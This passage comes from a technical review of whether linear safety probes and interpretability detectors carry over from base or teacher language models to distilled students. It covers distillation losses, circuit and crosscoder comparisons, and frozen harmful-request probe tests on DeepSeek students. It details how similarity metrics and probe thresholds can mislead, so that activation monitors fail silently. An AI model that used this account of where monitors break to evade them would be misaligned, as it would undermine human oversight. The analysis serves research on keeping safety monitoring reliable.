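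More recently, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, distilled an embedding model with 7.57 billion parameters into a Turkish one with a backbone 51 times smaller. From the student's starting checkpoint to the distilled model, average cosine similarity fell from 0.984 to 0.085 and effective rank rose from 117.9 to 157.2. The fall in cosine similarity may largely reflect a shift in the mean, and the rise in rank can't be attributed to imitation alone because the training loss also rewarded orthogonality. There are also CKA values for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, but no study of a language model has repeated Thayani's experiment by varying the loss and tracking both rank and probe accuracy.

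### Losses that copy the teacher's geometry

Developers who want a student to keep the teacher's internal structure can add a loss that compares the two models' features. When the models have different widths, this loss is usually the squared error after a learned linear map. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) prove in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* that this loss can be exactly zero even when the two models arrange their features differently.

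The n features are represented as unit vectors, stacked as the rows of Rₜ for the teacher and Rₛ for the student. The Gram matrix K = RRᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of features, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose two features are at 90° in the teacher and 60° in the student. An invertible projection P can stretch the student's plane until the angle is 90°, so the loss can reach zero while the angle in the student stays at 60°. In general, zero projection loss guarantees equal Gram matrices only if P preserves lengths and angles, apart from special cases in which the student's features have no component in the directions that P distorts.

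This failure is less serious for linear probes, because a developer who keeps P can still transfer the teacher's linear probe to the student. But developers often discard P after training.

A CKA loss (1 − CKA) close to zero still allows a large total difference between the teacher's and student's Gram matrices. Bhattarai and colleagues show this by shrinking every teacher feature slightly and adding the same small component to all of them, which changes each inner product k to (1 − ε)k + ε. With ε = 0.1, the inner product of features at right angles rises from 0 to 0.1, and that of opposite features rises from −1 to −0.8. The CKA loss is at most ε, but the total difference between the Gram matrices grows with the number of features. This change would hardly hurt a linear probe, since it only rescales and shifts the scores. The four-prompt example above is more worrying for detectors, because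 the signal disappears even though the CKA loss is only 0.0001.

Bhattarai and colleagues propose two replacements. One is the Gram-matrix loss ‖Kₜ − Kₛ‖. The other is the Procrustes distance, which rotates the student to fit the teacher as closely as possible and measures what is left:

D² = tr(Kₜ) + tr(Kₛ) − 2‖RₛᵀRₜ‖∗

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of its singular values. Both losses are zero only when the Gram matrices are equal. In the four-prompt example, D² is 8 out of a possible 808, or about 1%, compared with 0.01% for the CKA loss. Procrustes is therefore more sensitive than CKA to small directions, but large coordinates can still dominate it.

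Zero loss would not guarantee that a frozen probe is reliable, and real training never reaches zero. The table shows what each of these losses leaves undetermined even at zero.

| Loss on hidden states | Freedom left to the student | What a teacher's linear probe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, equal widths | None | No change |
| Cosine, equal widths | The length of each activation | A correction for length |
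| Squared error after a learned projection | A linear map | The projection |
| Procrustes or Gram matrix | A rotation or reflection | That rotation or reflection |
| CKA | A rotation or reflection, a shift and an overall scale | A correction for all three |

Bhattarai and colleagues first tested the losses on 22,026 artificial, nearly orthogonal features in a 1,000-dimensional space, with a 500-dimensional student space. Training with the Procrustes or Gram matrix loss kept the most features nearly orthogonal. With the CKA loss, the number of nearly orthogonal features fell substantially even though the loss was close to zero.

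The gains on real models were smaller. The BERT experiments matched one middle layer between a 24-layer teacher and a student made by removing half the layers of BERT-base. Adding Procrustes to the usual output losses gave 54.97 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, compared with 52.04 for CKA. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 65.70 and 64.62. Procrustes without any output loss scored only 11.94 on CoLA, so copying the geometry of one layer was not enough to teach the student the task.

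The OPT experiments distilled a 13-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.3-billion-parameter student for instruction following, matching activations only at the last layer. Procrustes matching scored 0.02 to 0.11 points higher than CKA matching on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Bhattarai and colleagues report a gain of about 2 points over earlier methods that match only outputs, and CKA achieves nearly all of that gain.

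### Matching hidden states on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies a training signal for every token. The usual signal is the teacher's next-token distribution. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the average squared difference between the two models' activations, taken at every layer over the last 2,000 tokens of the response.

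Their argument for doing so extends the point that outputs constrain activations only loosely. Let σ₁ and σ_d be the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix that maps final activations to logits. For the same output loss, the squared length of an activation difference can be (σ₁/σ_d)² times as large along the matrix's weakest direction as along its strongest. If σ₁/σ_d is 100, that factor is 10,000.

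In the main experiment, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the DeepSeek students from earlier, and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further training with reinforcement learning. Their final-layer activations already had a cosine similarity of 95% before distillation. Training the student to match the teacher's hidden states raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 32.9% to 49.8%, close to the teacher's 50.8%. The best method that used only the teacher's outputs reached 47.1%.

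This loss is the most promising one in the section for detectors, because it pulls each coordinate of the student's activations towards the same coordinate of the teacher's at every layer. A frozen teacher probe should have a good chance of working on the student. It may well have worked before distillation too, given how similar the models already were.

Unrelated models need an intermediate step. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of width 2,560, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base has 28 layers of width 2,048. Yang, Zhu and colleagues pair the layers by relative depth, take the teacher's eight directions of greatest variance at each layer, and fit a linear map from the student's activations to the teacher's coordinates along those directions. They then freeze this "bridge" and train the student through it. The projected activations had a cosine similarity of 95% when the bridge used eight directions, but only 77%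 when it used 2,048. This loss does not directly preserve a harmfulness direction that lies outside the eight.

Training with the bridge also proved unstable. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used it to train the same pair of models and tracked accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 25% to 46% in ten steps, then fell to 11% by step 62, even as the similarity that the loss was optimising kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98. The OPRD experiments had found a benefit for this pair, but their result came from the best saved checkpoint, whereas the LastOPD result came from the last.

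High similarity scores were unreliable even before training. The middle layers of the two Qwen models had a CKA of 0.99, although one model scored 24.5% on MATH-500 and the other 82.9%. A few very large coordinates produced the high score, as in the four-prompt example. In the five models that Yang, Fang and colleagues examined, the largest coordinate was 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. Removing the largest 1% of coordinates cut the projected similarity at the first training step from 0.88 to 0.29.

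Those coordinates inflate the similarity score, but they don't seem to cause the collapse. Leaving them out of the loss lowered the final accuracy from 11.3% to 5.6%. Pairing each student layer with the teacher layer of highest CKA also failed. Retraining only the student's output matrix didn't help either, which is evidence against the idea that the hidden states were fine and the output layer just no longer matched them.

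Adding the ordinary output loss prevented the collapse, but accuracy reached 53.7%, only slightly above the 53.4% from the output loss alone. Yang, Fang and colleagues raised accuracy to 58.95% by matching only the last layer and fading that term out over the first ten steps while fading the output loss in. When kept on throughout training, a Gram-matrix loss gave 46.2% and the plain hidden-state loss gave 53.8%, so the advantage of copying inner products seen on BERT and OPT did not appear here.

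Matching all hidden states throughout training caused no collapse in the related pair, whose depth-matched layers had an average CKA of 0.983, compared with 0.684 for the Qwen pair. The student scored 87.2% on MATH-500, slightly better than the 86.0% from matching outputs alone. Yang, Fang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated teacher's activations contain a part the student can use and a part it can't, and that long training forces the student to imitate the unusable part. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, and each comes from a single training run.

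A probe experiment in the same paper suggests why pairing layers by depth is risky. The researchers trained linear probes to read a partial sum, such as the value of a + b while the model computes a + b + c. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy reached 94% by layer 9 of 36, while in the undistilled Qwen3-1.7B-Base it peaked at layer 18 of 28. If safety signals also peak at different depths in unrelated models, a team moving a probe between them would need to find the right layer as well as the right map.

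### Copying structure to pass on robustness

A student can also inherit a useful behaviour through a loss that doesn't tie its activations to the teacher's coordinates. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) adds to the student's ordinary task loss a term, 1 − CKA, that compares one layer of the student with one layer of a teacher that has the desired behaviour. In the main experiments, that behaviour is robustness to noise, blur and other image corruptions. The teacher learned from corrupted images, but the student trains only on clean images from a different dataset.

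With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, the method raised the students' accuracy over clean and corrupted images by an average of 4.5 points across three architectures. This closed 32.6% of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, twice as much as the next best method, while matching activations through a learned linear map gave much smaller gains. The method also worked when the student was 25 times larger than the teacher, but closed only 22.4% of the gap.

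Pogoncheff and Beyeler then trained students from 144 different teachers on three datasets, for a total of 432 teacher-student pairs. Three properties of the teacher's activations explained 74% to 86% of the variation in how much robustness the student gained. The strongest predictor was how well the teacher's features kept their predictive value on corrupted images. The other two came from linear probes that measured how much information the teacher's activations contained about the student's own task.

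The language results are more mixed. When GPT-2 Small supervised larger GPT-2 models, adding the CKA loss helped on science questions, closing 24.2% of the gap for GPT-2 Large instead of 17.7%. It hurt GPT-2 Medium on commonsense questions and made no difference on yes/no questions. In the version of the paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Pogoncheff and Beyeler also report better safety alignment in language models when they combine BIRD with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That result concerns the student's behaviour, and because CKA ignores rotations, a student could inherit safer behaviour from its teacher while its activations are meaningless to the teacher's frozen probe.

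### No safety detector among the tests

None of these experiments ran a safety detector on the distilled student. Thayani's probes on the distilled students classified images, the partial-sum probes decoded arithmetic, and the BIRD probes measured whether a teacher suited a task. Each probe was also newly trained on the model it was applied to, so it could detect whether information had been erased but not whether its representation had shifted.

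A direct test would train several students from the same checkpoint, all with the teacher's width, and vary only the distillation loss. Researchers would then score each student with the teacher's frozen harmfulness probe and with a new one trained on that student's activations. Comparing the two scores would help show whether the student's representation of harmfulness had moved or been lost.

Such results would help developers who train their own students and can choose the loss. Our team can't use them, because DeepSeek trained its students without a hidden-state loss. Whatever keeps the old Llama probe working on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B must come from the starting checkpoint.

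## Circuits and features compared in teacher and student

A student can lose one ability, or perform it in a different layer, while similarity scores for whole layers stay high. To find such changes, several groups have compared teachers and students in finer detail. Some look for circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. Others split activations into features and count how many the two models share.

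The components of a circuit are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block, so it has 156 components. DistilGPT-2 has six such layers, so it has 78 components.

### Ablation and activation patching

Both methods start by measuring how well the model does a task, usually with the logit difference between the correct next token and a plausible wrong one. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 means the correct token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the wrong one, and a negative difference means the wrong token is more likely.

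Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with its average over many corrupted prompts, which carries no information about the current prompt. The researcher then measures the logit difference again. If the logit difference falls from 6 to 4, the performance change is −33%. A small change doesn't prove the component was unused, because some models have backup heads that take over when the main one is ablated.

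Activation patching restores information instead of removing it. The researcher saves the activations from a normal prompt, runs the model on a corrupted prompt (for example, one with its numbers scrambled), and copies one saved activation into the corrupted run. If the model favours the right answer again, the patched component carried information needed to produce that answer. Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components.

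### Heads lost, merged and kept

Haskins and Adams applied these methods to a counting task. Each prompt contains a series of short phrases with rising numbers, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model must supply the next number. A model's circuit consists of the components whose ablation reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Ablating everything outside the circuit left both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 with about 80% of their original logit difference. They then paired the two models' attention heads by comparing which tokens each head attends to.

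| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | Change when ablated, GPT-2 | Change when ablated, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | −27.83% | – |
| Detects numerals | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moves numerals to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | −34.94% | −77.57% |

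Some feed-forward blocks changed too. The student's block in layer 4 resembles the teacher's blocks in layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, so Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged those two blocks. The teacher's block in layer 8 pushes the model towards repeating the last number. The student has no clear counterpart to this block, and its absence helps the student on this task.

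The study's main finding is that the student relies more heavily on single heads, but the percentages exaggerate this somewhat. Each is a share of the model's own logit difference, which was 6.1 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. Ablating the numeral detector lowers the logit difference by about 2.0 in GPT-2 and about 3.3 in DistilGPT-2. Ablating the head that moves numerals lowers it by nearly the same amount in both, 2.5 and 2.7.

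Ablating a component reduced performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The average reductions were 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT, and 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% in its pruned student, Minitron-4B. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so one would expect the average component to matter about twice as much even if no backups were lost.

Haskins and Adams also found some direct evidence that the student lacks backup heads. When they patched the layer that detects numerals, two heads in GPT-2 restored performance, one of them probably a backup, but only one head did in DistilGPT-2. They had no six-layer model trained without a teacher to compare with, so the lost redundancy may come from the student's smaller size, as they suggest, rather than from distillation.

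For a team that uses probes, the layer where information appears may matter more than how many heads produce it. Haskins and Adams trained new linear probes on every layer of both models. The numbers in the prompt became perfectly readable from layer 6 in GPT-2 and from layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. Probes for the next number peaked at 94% accuracy in layer 9 of GPT-2, but at only 78% in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2.

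### Comparing layers by number and by depth

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, measured the effect of depth directly on the same pair. They ran 1,000 short children's stories through both models and computed CKA both between layers with the same number and between layers at the same relative depth. The second comparison paired the student's layers 0 to 5 with the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

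The first layers were almost identical, with a CKA of 0.9998. The student's last layer, layer 5, had a CKA of only 0.314 with GPT-2's layer 5 but 0.790 with GPT-2's layer 11. A team that moved a layer-5 probe from GPT-2 to layer 5 of DistilGPT-2 would therefore be applying it to a later stage of the computation than the one it was trained on.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also applied sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to the student without retraining them. This resembles a frozen-probe test with thousands of detectors. For each feature, they correlated its activations in the two models on the same text. Matching layers by relative depth gave an average correlation of about 0.53 in the middle and last layers, compared with 0.086 when they matched layer 5 to layer 5. The features that carried over were only about half as strong in the student, so a detector with a fixed threshold would miss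 many cases.

In the first layer, the average correlation was only 0.34 even though CKA was 0.9998, so a high CKA did not guarantee that individual detectors would agree. These feature figures are rough, though. At some layers, the average number of active features fell by more than a thousand from teacher to student, so over a thousand must have been active at once on GPT-2. That is far too many for a sparse dictionary and suggests that the dictionary did not fit GPT-2's activations well.

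### One circuit kept and one lost

The same study looked for two circuits that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. The greater-than circuit completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 gave later years a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. Head 1 of layer 9 attends to the starting year in GPT-2, and head 1 of layer 4 does so in DistilGPT-2. The two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945.

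Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as an active remapping of the head into a shallower model, but it may have a simpler cause. The best-matching heads have the same number within their layer in both models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence with 12 heads per layer. GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9 pair with DistilGPT-2's layers 2, 3 and 4. Both patterns would follow if DistilGPT-2's layers began as copies of GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. In that case, head 1 of GPT-2's layer 9 was in the student's layer 4 from the start and didn't move there during training.

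This reading also accounts for the losses on the counting task. The missing head for repeated items was in layer 1 and the missing feed-forward block was in layer 8, and neither layer is on that list. Two other observations fit less well. Head 5 of layer 1 matters for the greater-than task in both models, although the student's layer 1 would have started as GPT-2's layer 2. Of the two pairs of heads that Haskins and Adams matched in BERT and DistilBERT, one has different head numbers, and the other shares a number but links the teacher's layer 4 to the student's layer 0. Still, much of what looks like reorganisation during distillation may just reflect which layers the developers copied.

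The second circuit identifies indirect objects. After "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2, early heads detect that "John" appears twice, later heads suppress it, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the remaining name to the end. GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, compared with only 35.2% for DistilGPT-2. The average logit difference was 2.94 for GPT-2 and −0.47 for DistilGPT-2.

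Guessing between two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name occurs more often, though they didn't test this. They searched the student for replacement name movers and found none. One candidate head's attention pattern correlated at 0.78 with that of a GPT-2 name mover, but the candidate didn't favour the indirect object. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence of a shared function. This applies to the greater-than head too, although that head also contributes strongly to the student's correct answers.

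Their explanation is that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. A related explanation is that the student may have started with copies of GPT-2's layer-9 name movers but not of layers 5, 6 and 8, which contain several of the heads that feed them. Two circuits in one pair of models are too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

### A high alignment score for a lost circuit

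Haskins and Adams studied the same indirect-object task in the same two models and gave the pair an alignment score of 0.918 out of 1. The way the score works explains why it seems to contradict the finding that the circuit is gone.

The score first gives each component c an influence I(c), which is the drop in logit difference when that component is ablated, divided by the largest such drop in the same model. It then pairs each teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar. If S is the similarity of a pair and n is the number of pairs, the alignment score is

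A = (1/n) Σ S · (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A pair with similarity 0.95 and no influence in either model contributes 0.95, so components with no influence can raise the score more than influential components whose influence differs between the models.

Suppose 150 of GPT-2's 156 components are idle on a task and match idle student components with a similarity of 0.95. Only the other six affect the teacher's performance, with an influence of 1 each, but their matches in the student are idle. Those six pairs contribute zero, and the score is still 150 × 0.95 / 156 = 0.91. Because influence is divided by the largest drop within each model, the score also doesn't show whether the student can do the task.

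The published scores show the same problem. The logit differences in the table come from the averages and gaps that Haskins and Adams report.

| Task | Teacher and student | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-4B | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Counting in digits | Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-4B | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
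| Counting in digits | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| Counting in words | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
| Counting in digits | BERT, DistilBERT | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| Counting in digits | GPT-2, DistilBERT (not a teacher and student) | 0.765 | 6.12 | −0.17 |

DistilGPT-2 gets almost the same score for counting in digits, which it does well, as for counting in words, where it prefers the wrong answer. Even two models that are not teacher and student score 0.765, so scores around 0.9 are weaker results than they seem. The score also depends on the sample. With 100 prompts instead of 384, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.865 on counting in digits, a larger change than the gap between any two of its tasks. However, the ranking of the three teacher-student pairs stayed the same under every variant of the formula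 that Haskins and Adams tried.

The prompts don't explain the conflict, because the two studies used the same kind and in both, DistilGPT-2 fails on them. Haskins and Adams state in an appendix that the student cannot do the task reliably. They found only a loose match for a name mover, and it attended much less to the correct name.

Layer matching affects one part of the evidence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched only the student heads whose layer and head numbers appear in GPT-2's circuit, which is a poor way to find the corresponding heads if GPT-2's layer 4 became the student's layer 2. But their search for name movers was not limited to those heads, and the student's wrong answers don't depend on how layers are matched. The indirect-object circuit doesn't work in DistilGPT-2, even though most of its components resemble GPT-2's.

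A detector might still work where a circuit has failed, because a model can represent information it doesn't use. Neither study trained a probe to test whether DistilGPT-2's activations still identify the right name. The results are also only indirect evidence about safety. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was never trained to refuse requests, so it had no refusal circuit to pass on. Nobody has mapped a safety circuit in the larger Llama pair before and after distillation in this way.

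### Features shared with the starting checkpoint

Circuits take a lot of manual work to map, so studies of newer models mostly compare features. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token, computes one list of feature strengths f, and reconstructs each model's activation from that list with a separate set of directions:

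reconstruction for model m = D_m f + b_m

Each feature has one strength across both models but a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction has length 3 in the student and 1 in the other model, the student's share is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means only the student seems to have it.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of three DeepSeek students (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). They compared each student with its Qwen base model rather than with DeepSeek-R1, so the results describe how each student changed from that starting checkpoint.

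Most features were shared. Among the features most specific to the students, some fire when a model expresses doubt about its reasoning, often at the word "wait", and others fire when it checks an answer. Removing the features that were more specific to the student made words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" less likely in the student but hardly affected the base model. Adding the direction of a single feature made a student write out very long reasoning for 5 − 1.

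Some of these features may already exist in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the type of crosscoder loss that Baek and Tegmark used, which penalises the length of every direction. If a feature is weak in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, so the feature appears to belong only to the tuned model. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that many supposedly chat-only features were present in both. Using a loss that keeps only the strongest features in each batch largely fixed the problem. With this loss, they still found some features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusal, so later training can add features that matter for safety.

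Features can also have misleading labels, since a "reasoning" feature that fires on "wait" may simply detect the word. Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning, and 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning" features became active.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) supports the view that distillation reuses representations the base model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues ran the same reasoning traces through our team's student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they computed a direction from activations shortly before the trace backtracks, meaning that it drops one approach and tries another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction made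 the student backtrack more, but neither had that effect on the base model.

The student had therefore kept the direction but learned to use it differently. Although the direction affected the student's backtracking, it was a poor detector of it. Ward and colleagues found the direction active across much of the text, with no clear relation to where the student backtracked.

Baek and Tegmark also tested whether distillation makes activations more orderly. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" should be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four activations should form a parallelogram. For activations a, b, c and d, the loss is

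‖a − b − c + d‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)

The loss is zero for a perfect parallelogram. At 1.5 billion parameters, the base model mostly had a lower loss than the student, but at 14 billion the student had a lower loss on every type of word pair tested. Size may not be the only reason, since DeepSeek built its two smallest students from mathematics models and the 14-billion-parameter one from a general model. A lower loss also doesn't show whether an old probe would still work, because rotating all the activations would leave the loss unchanged.

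### One crosscoder for all three models

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, made both comparisons at once by putting the student before distillation, the student after it and the teacher into a single crosscoder. They trained the student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, with one of three teachers. They used the crosscoder type that avoids most false "unique" features.

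Distillation created no new features in the student. Two seven-billion-parameter teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student gained none of them. Its average share in those features was 0.19 before and after training. The third teacher, a further-trained version of the student, had no features of its own.

In every setting, at least 98% of the features the student used often changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The largest changes brought the student closer to its teacher. For example, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student after distillation from the third teacher, and it fired 34% less often in that teacher than in the original student.

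These results favour detectors from the starting checkpoint over detectors from the teacher. A probe that reads features the student already had would probably still work, while a detector built on one of the teacher's own 42 features would detect little. But Yu and colleagues ran no safety probes and trained only on mathematics. With one of the larger teachers, the student's outputs hardly changed either, so the stability of its features is weak evidence.

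DeepSeek trained its students differently, by fine-tuning them on text that another model had written. Yu and colleagues tested a mild version of this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on its teacher's answers to mathematics problems, and again found no new features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that most features stay shared after either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but that the two methods differ greatly in how many features become specific to one model. According to Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning produced many such features in that study, where the training solutions came from a separate, stronger model. That setup is closer to DeepSeek's method, so some of the new features that Baek and Tegmark found may well be real.

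A student's outputs can move towards its teacher's while the student's features stay much the same. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students shared more of the teacher's strongest interactions (the combined effects of input words on the output) than base and fine-tuned models that had no teacher.

### Transferring a mechanism deliberately

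Ordinary distillation does not control whether a student adopts its teacher's circuits. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried to transfer a circuit deliberately from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to students with three and one billion parameters. The first of their two tasks was to track objects in boxes. Given "The keys are in Box C, the phone is in Box A", the model must recall what Box C contains. The second was to work out what a character in a story believes.

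The method starts with a known circuit in the teacher. It ablates heads in both models and pairs each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect on performance. It then trains only the student's circuit heads on the teacher's answers, adding a penalty of 1 − CKA to the loss for each pair.

On the box task, the three-billion-parameter student started at 72% accuracy. Training all its weights on the teacher's answers raised accuracy to 78%, while circuit distillation raised it to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%, and updated only about 11% of the heads. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 63%. On the belief task, circuit distillation had a smaller advantage over ordinary training, 65% against 63%.

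Wadhwa and colleagues then checked whether the one-billion-parameter student had adopted the mechanism. CKA similarity between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the method trains for that increase. As a more independent test, they used path patching to rank heads by causal importance. The correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.55.

The control condition, which trained the same heads only on the teacher's answers, is more informative about everyday distillation. CKA rose from 0.37 to 0.41 and the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.27. The student's task performance rose from 68% to 73%, but its internal structure did not become much more like the teacher's.

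*OPMD* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a teacher's activations into a student can make the student's answers break down, even when a map has been trained to bring those activations close to the student's own. A map trained to improve the student's outputs worked much better. The researchers therefore used this map to add teacher information to a frozen copy of the student, and trained the real student to reproduce the resulting activations. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 39.1%, compared with 35.3% for training on outputs alone.

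Neither method is designed to keep a teacher's probe working. CKA allows the outputs of the student's heads to be rotated relative to the teacher's, and OPMD expresses the teacher's information in the student's coordinates. Circuit distillation also needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task a little. A developer who wanted to transfer refusal this way would first have to find the teacher heads responsible for it.

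## Harmful-request probes tested on distilled models

Comparisons of geometry, circuits and features give only indirect evidence about detectors. Tsatsos tested a detector directly. He trained a linear probe for harmful requests on a base model and applied it unchanged to the DeepSeek student that started from that model. In all four model families, the probe ranked prompts about as well on the student as on the base model. But it tended to flag more harmless prompts on the students, so a team that kept its old threshold could get many more false alarms.

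### Four model families and two sets of prompts

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each one, the study also includes the DeepSeek student trained from it and the chat model its developer made from it by instruction tuning. All three models in a family have the same architecture and tokeniser, so the probe runs on each of them without a map between their activations.

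The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts written to expose models that refuse too readily. Its 250 safe prompts fall into ten types, such as homonyms, definitions and historical events, and its 200 unsafe prompts reuse the same alarming words. The earlier question about killing a Python process and its counterpart about killing a person both come from this set. A filter that looks for words such as "kill" would therefore do badly on it.

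Tsatsos merged each safe prompt type with its unsafe counterpart to form eight groups, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. A probe tested on homonyms was therefore trained without any homonym prompts, safe or unsafe. For each prompt, the probe's input was the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens.

The choice of layer also used only the seven training groups, so the test group did not influence it. At every layer, Tsatsos fitted a simple classifier to six of the training groups and scored it on the seventh, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The classifier judged each activation by how far it lay along the safety direction, which runs from the mean activation of safe prompts to that of unsafe prompts. Tsatsos then chose the layer with the best average score.

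A second set of 2,474 prompts showed whether the results depended on XSTest. It combined two benchmarks:

- OR-Bench supplied 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic.
- Alpaca supplied 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

For this set, Tsatsos trained each probe once on all of XSTest, at a fixed layer. The OR-Bench AUCs below measure how well each probe separates toxic prompts from alarming but harmless ones. Separating toxic prompts from ordinary instructions is much easier, and every probe did so with an AUC of at least 0.944.

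### Similar AUCs despite a rotated direction

| Base model | Rotation of the safety direction | XSTest: AUC on base, change on student | OR-Bench: AUC on base, change on student | Separation kept | cos θ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878, −0.003 | 0.747, −0.010 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908, −0.011 | 0.669, +0.042 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899, +0.003 | 0.702, +0.011 | 92% | 86% |
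| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931, +0.010 | 0.840, −0.015 | 95% | 86% |

Distillation had little effect on the frozen probes' AUC, even though it rotated the safety direction by more than 30° in every model family. New probes trained on the students scored 0.881 to 0.958 on XSTest, slightly higher than the original probes scored on the base models, so distillation didn't erase the signal. The gap between new and frozen probes was largest on the Llama student, where the new probe scored 0.930 and the frozen one 0.897.

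These results don't rule out a loss in probe performance, because the 95% intervals for the XSTest changes extend down to −0.045 for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B student and −0.034 for the Llama student. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because any two of the training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight test results are not independent. The OR-Bench intervals don't have this problem, and they exclude zero for the Llama student's gain and the 32-billion-parameter student's loss.

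The drop can also be larger on particular topics than on average. With the layer fixed at 17, the Llama probe's AUC fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy. The historical group has only 50 prompts, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain. Our team plans to deploy this Llama student, so it should still check its old probe on each kind of request it cares about.

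Instruction tuning gave similar results. It rotated the safety direction by 17.1° to 33.6° and changed the frozen probe's AUC by −0.006 to +0.027 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the AUC rose in all four families, by 0.011 to 0.053.

### Why the angle was a poor guide

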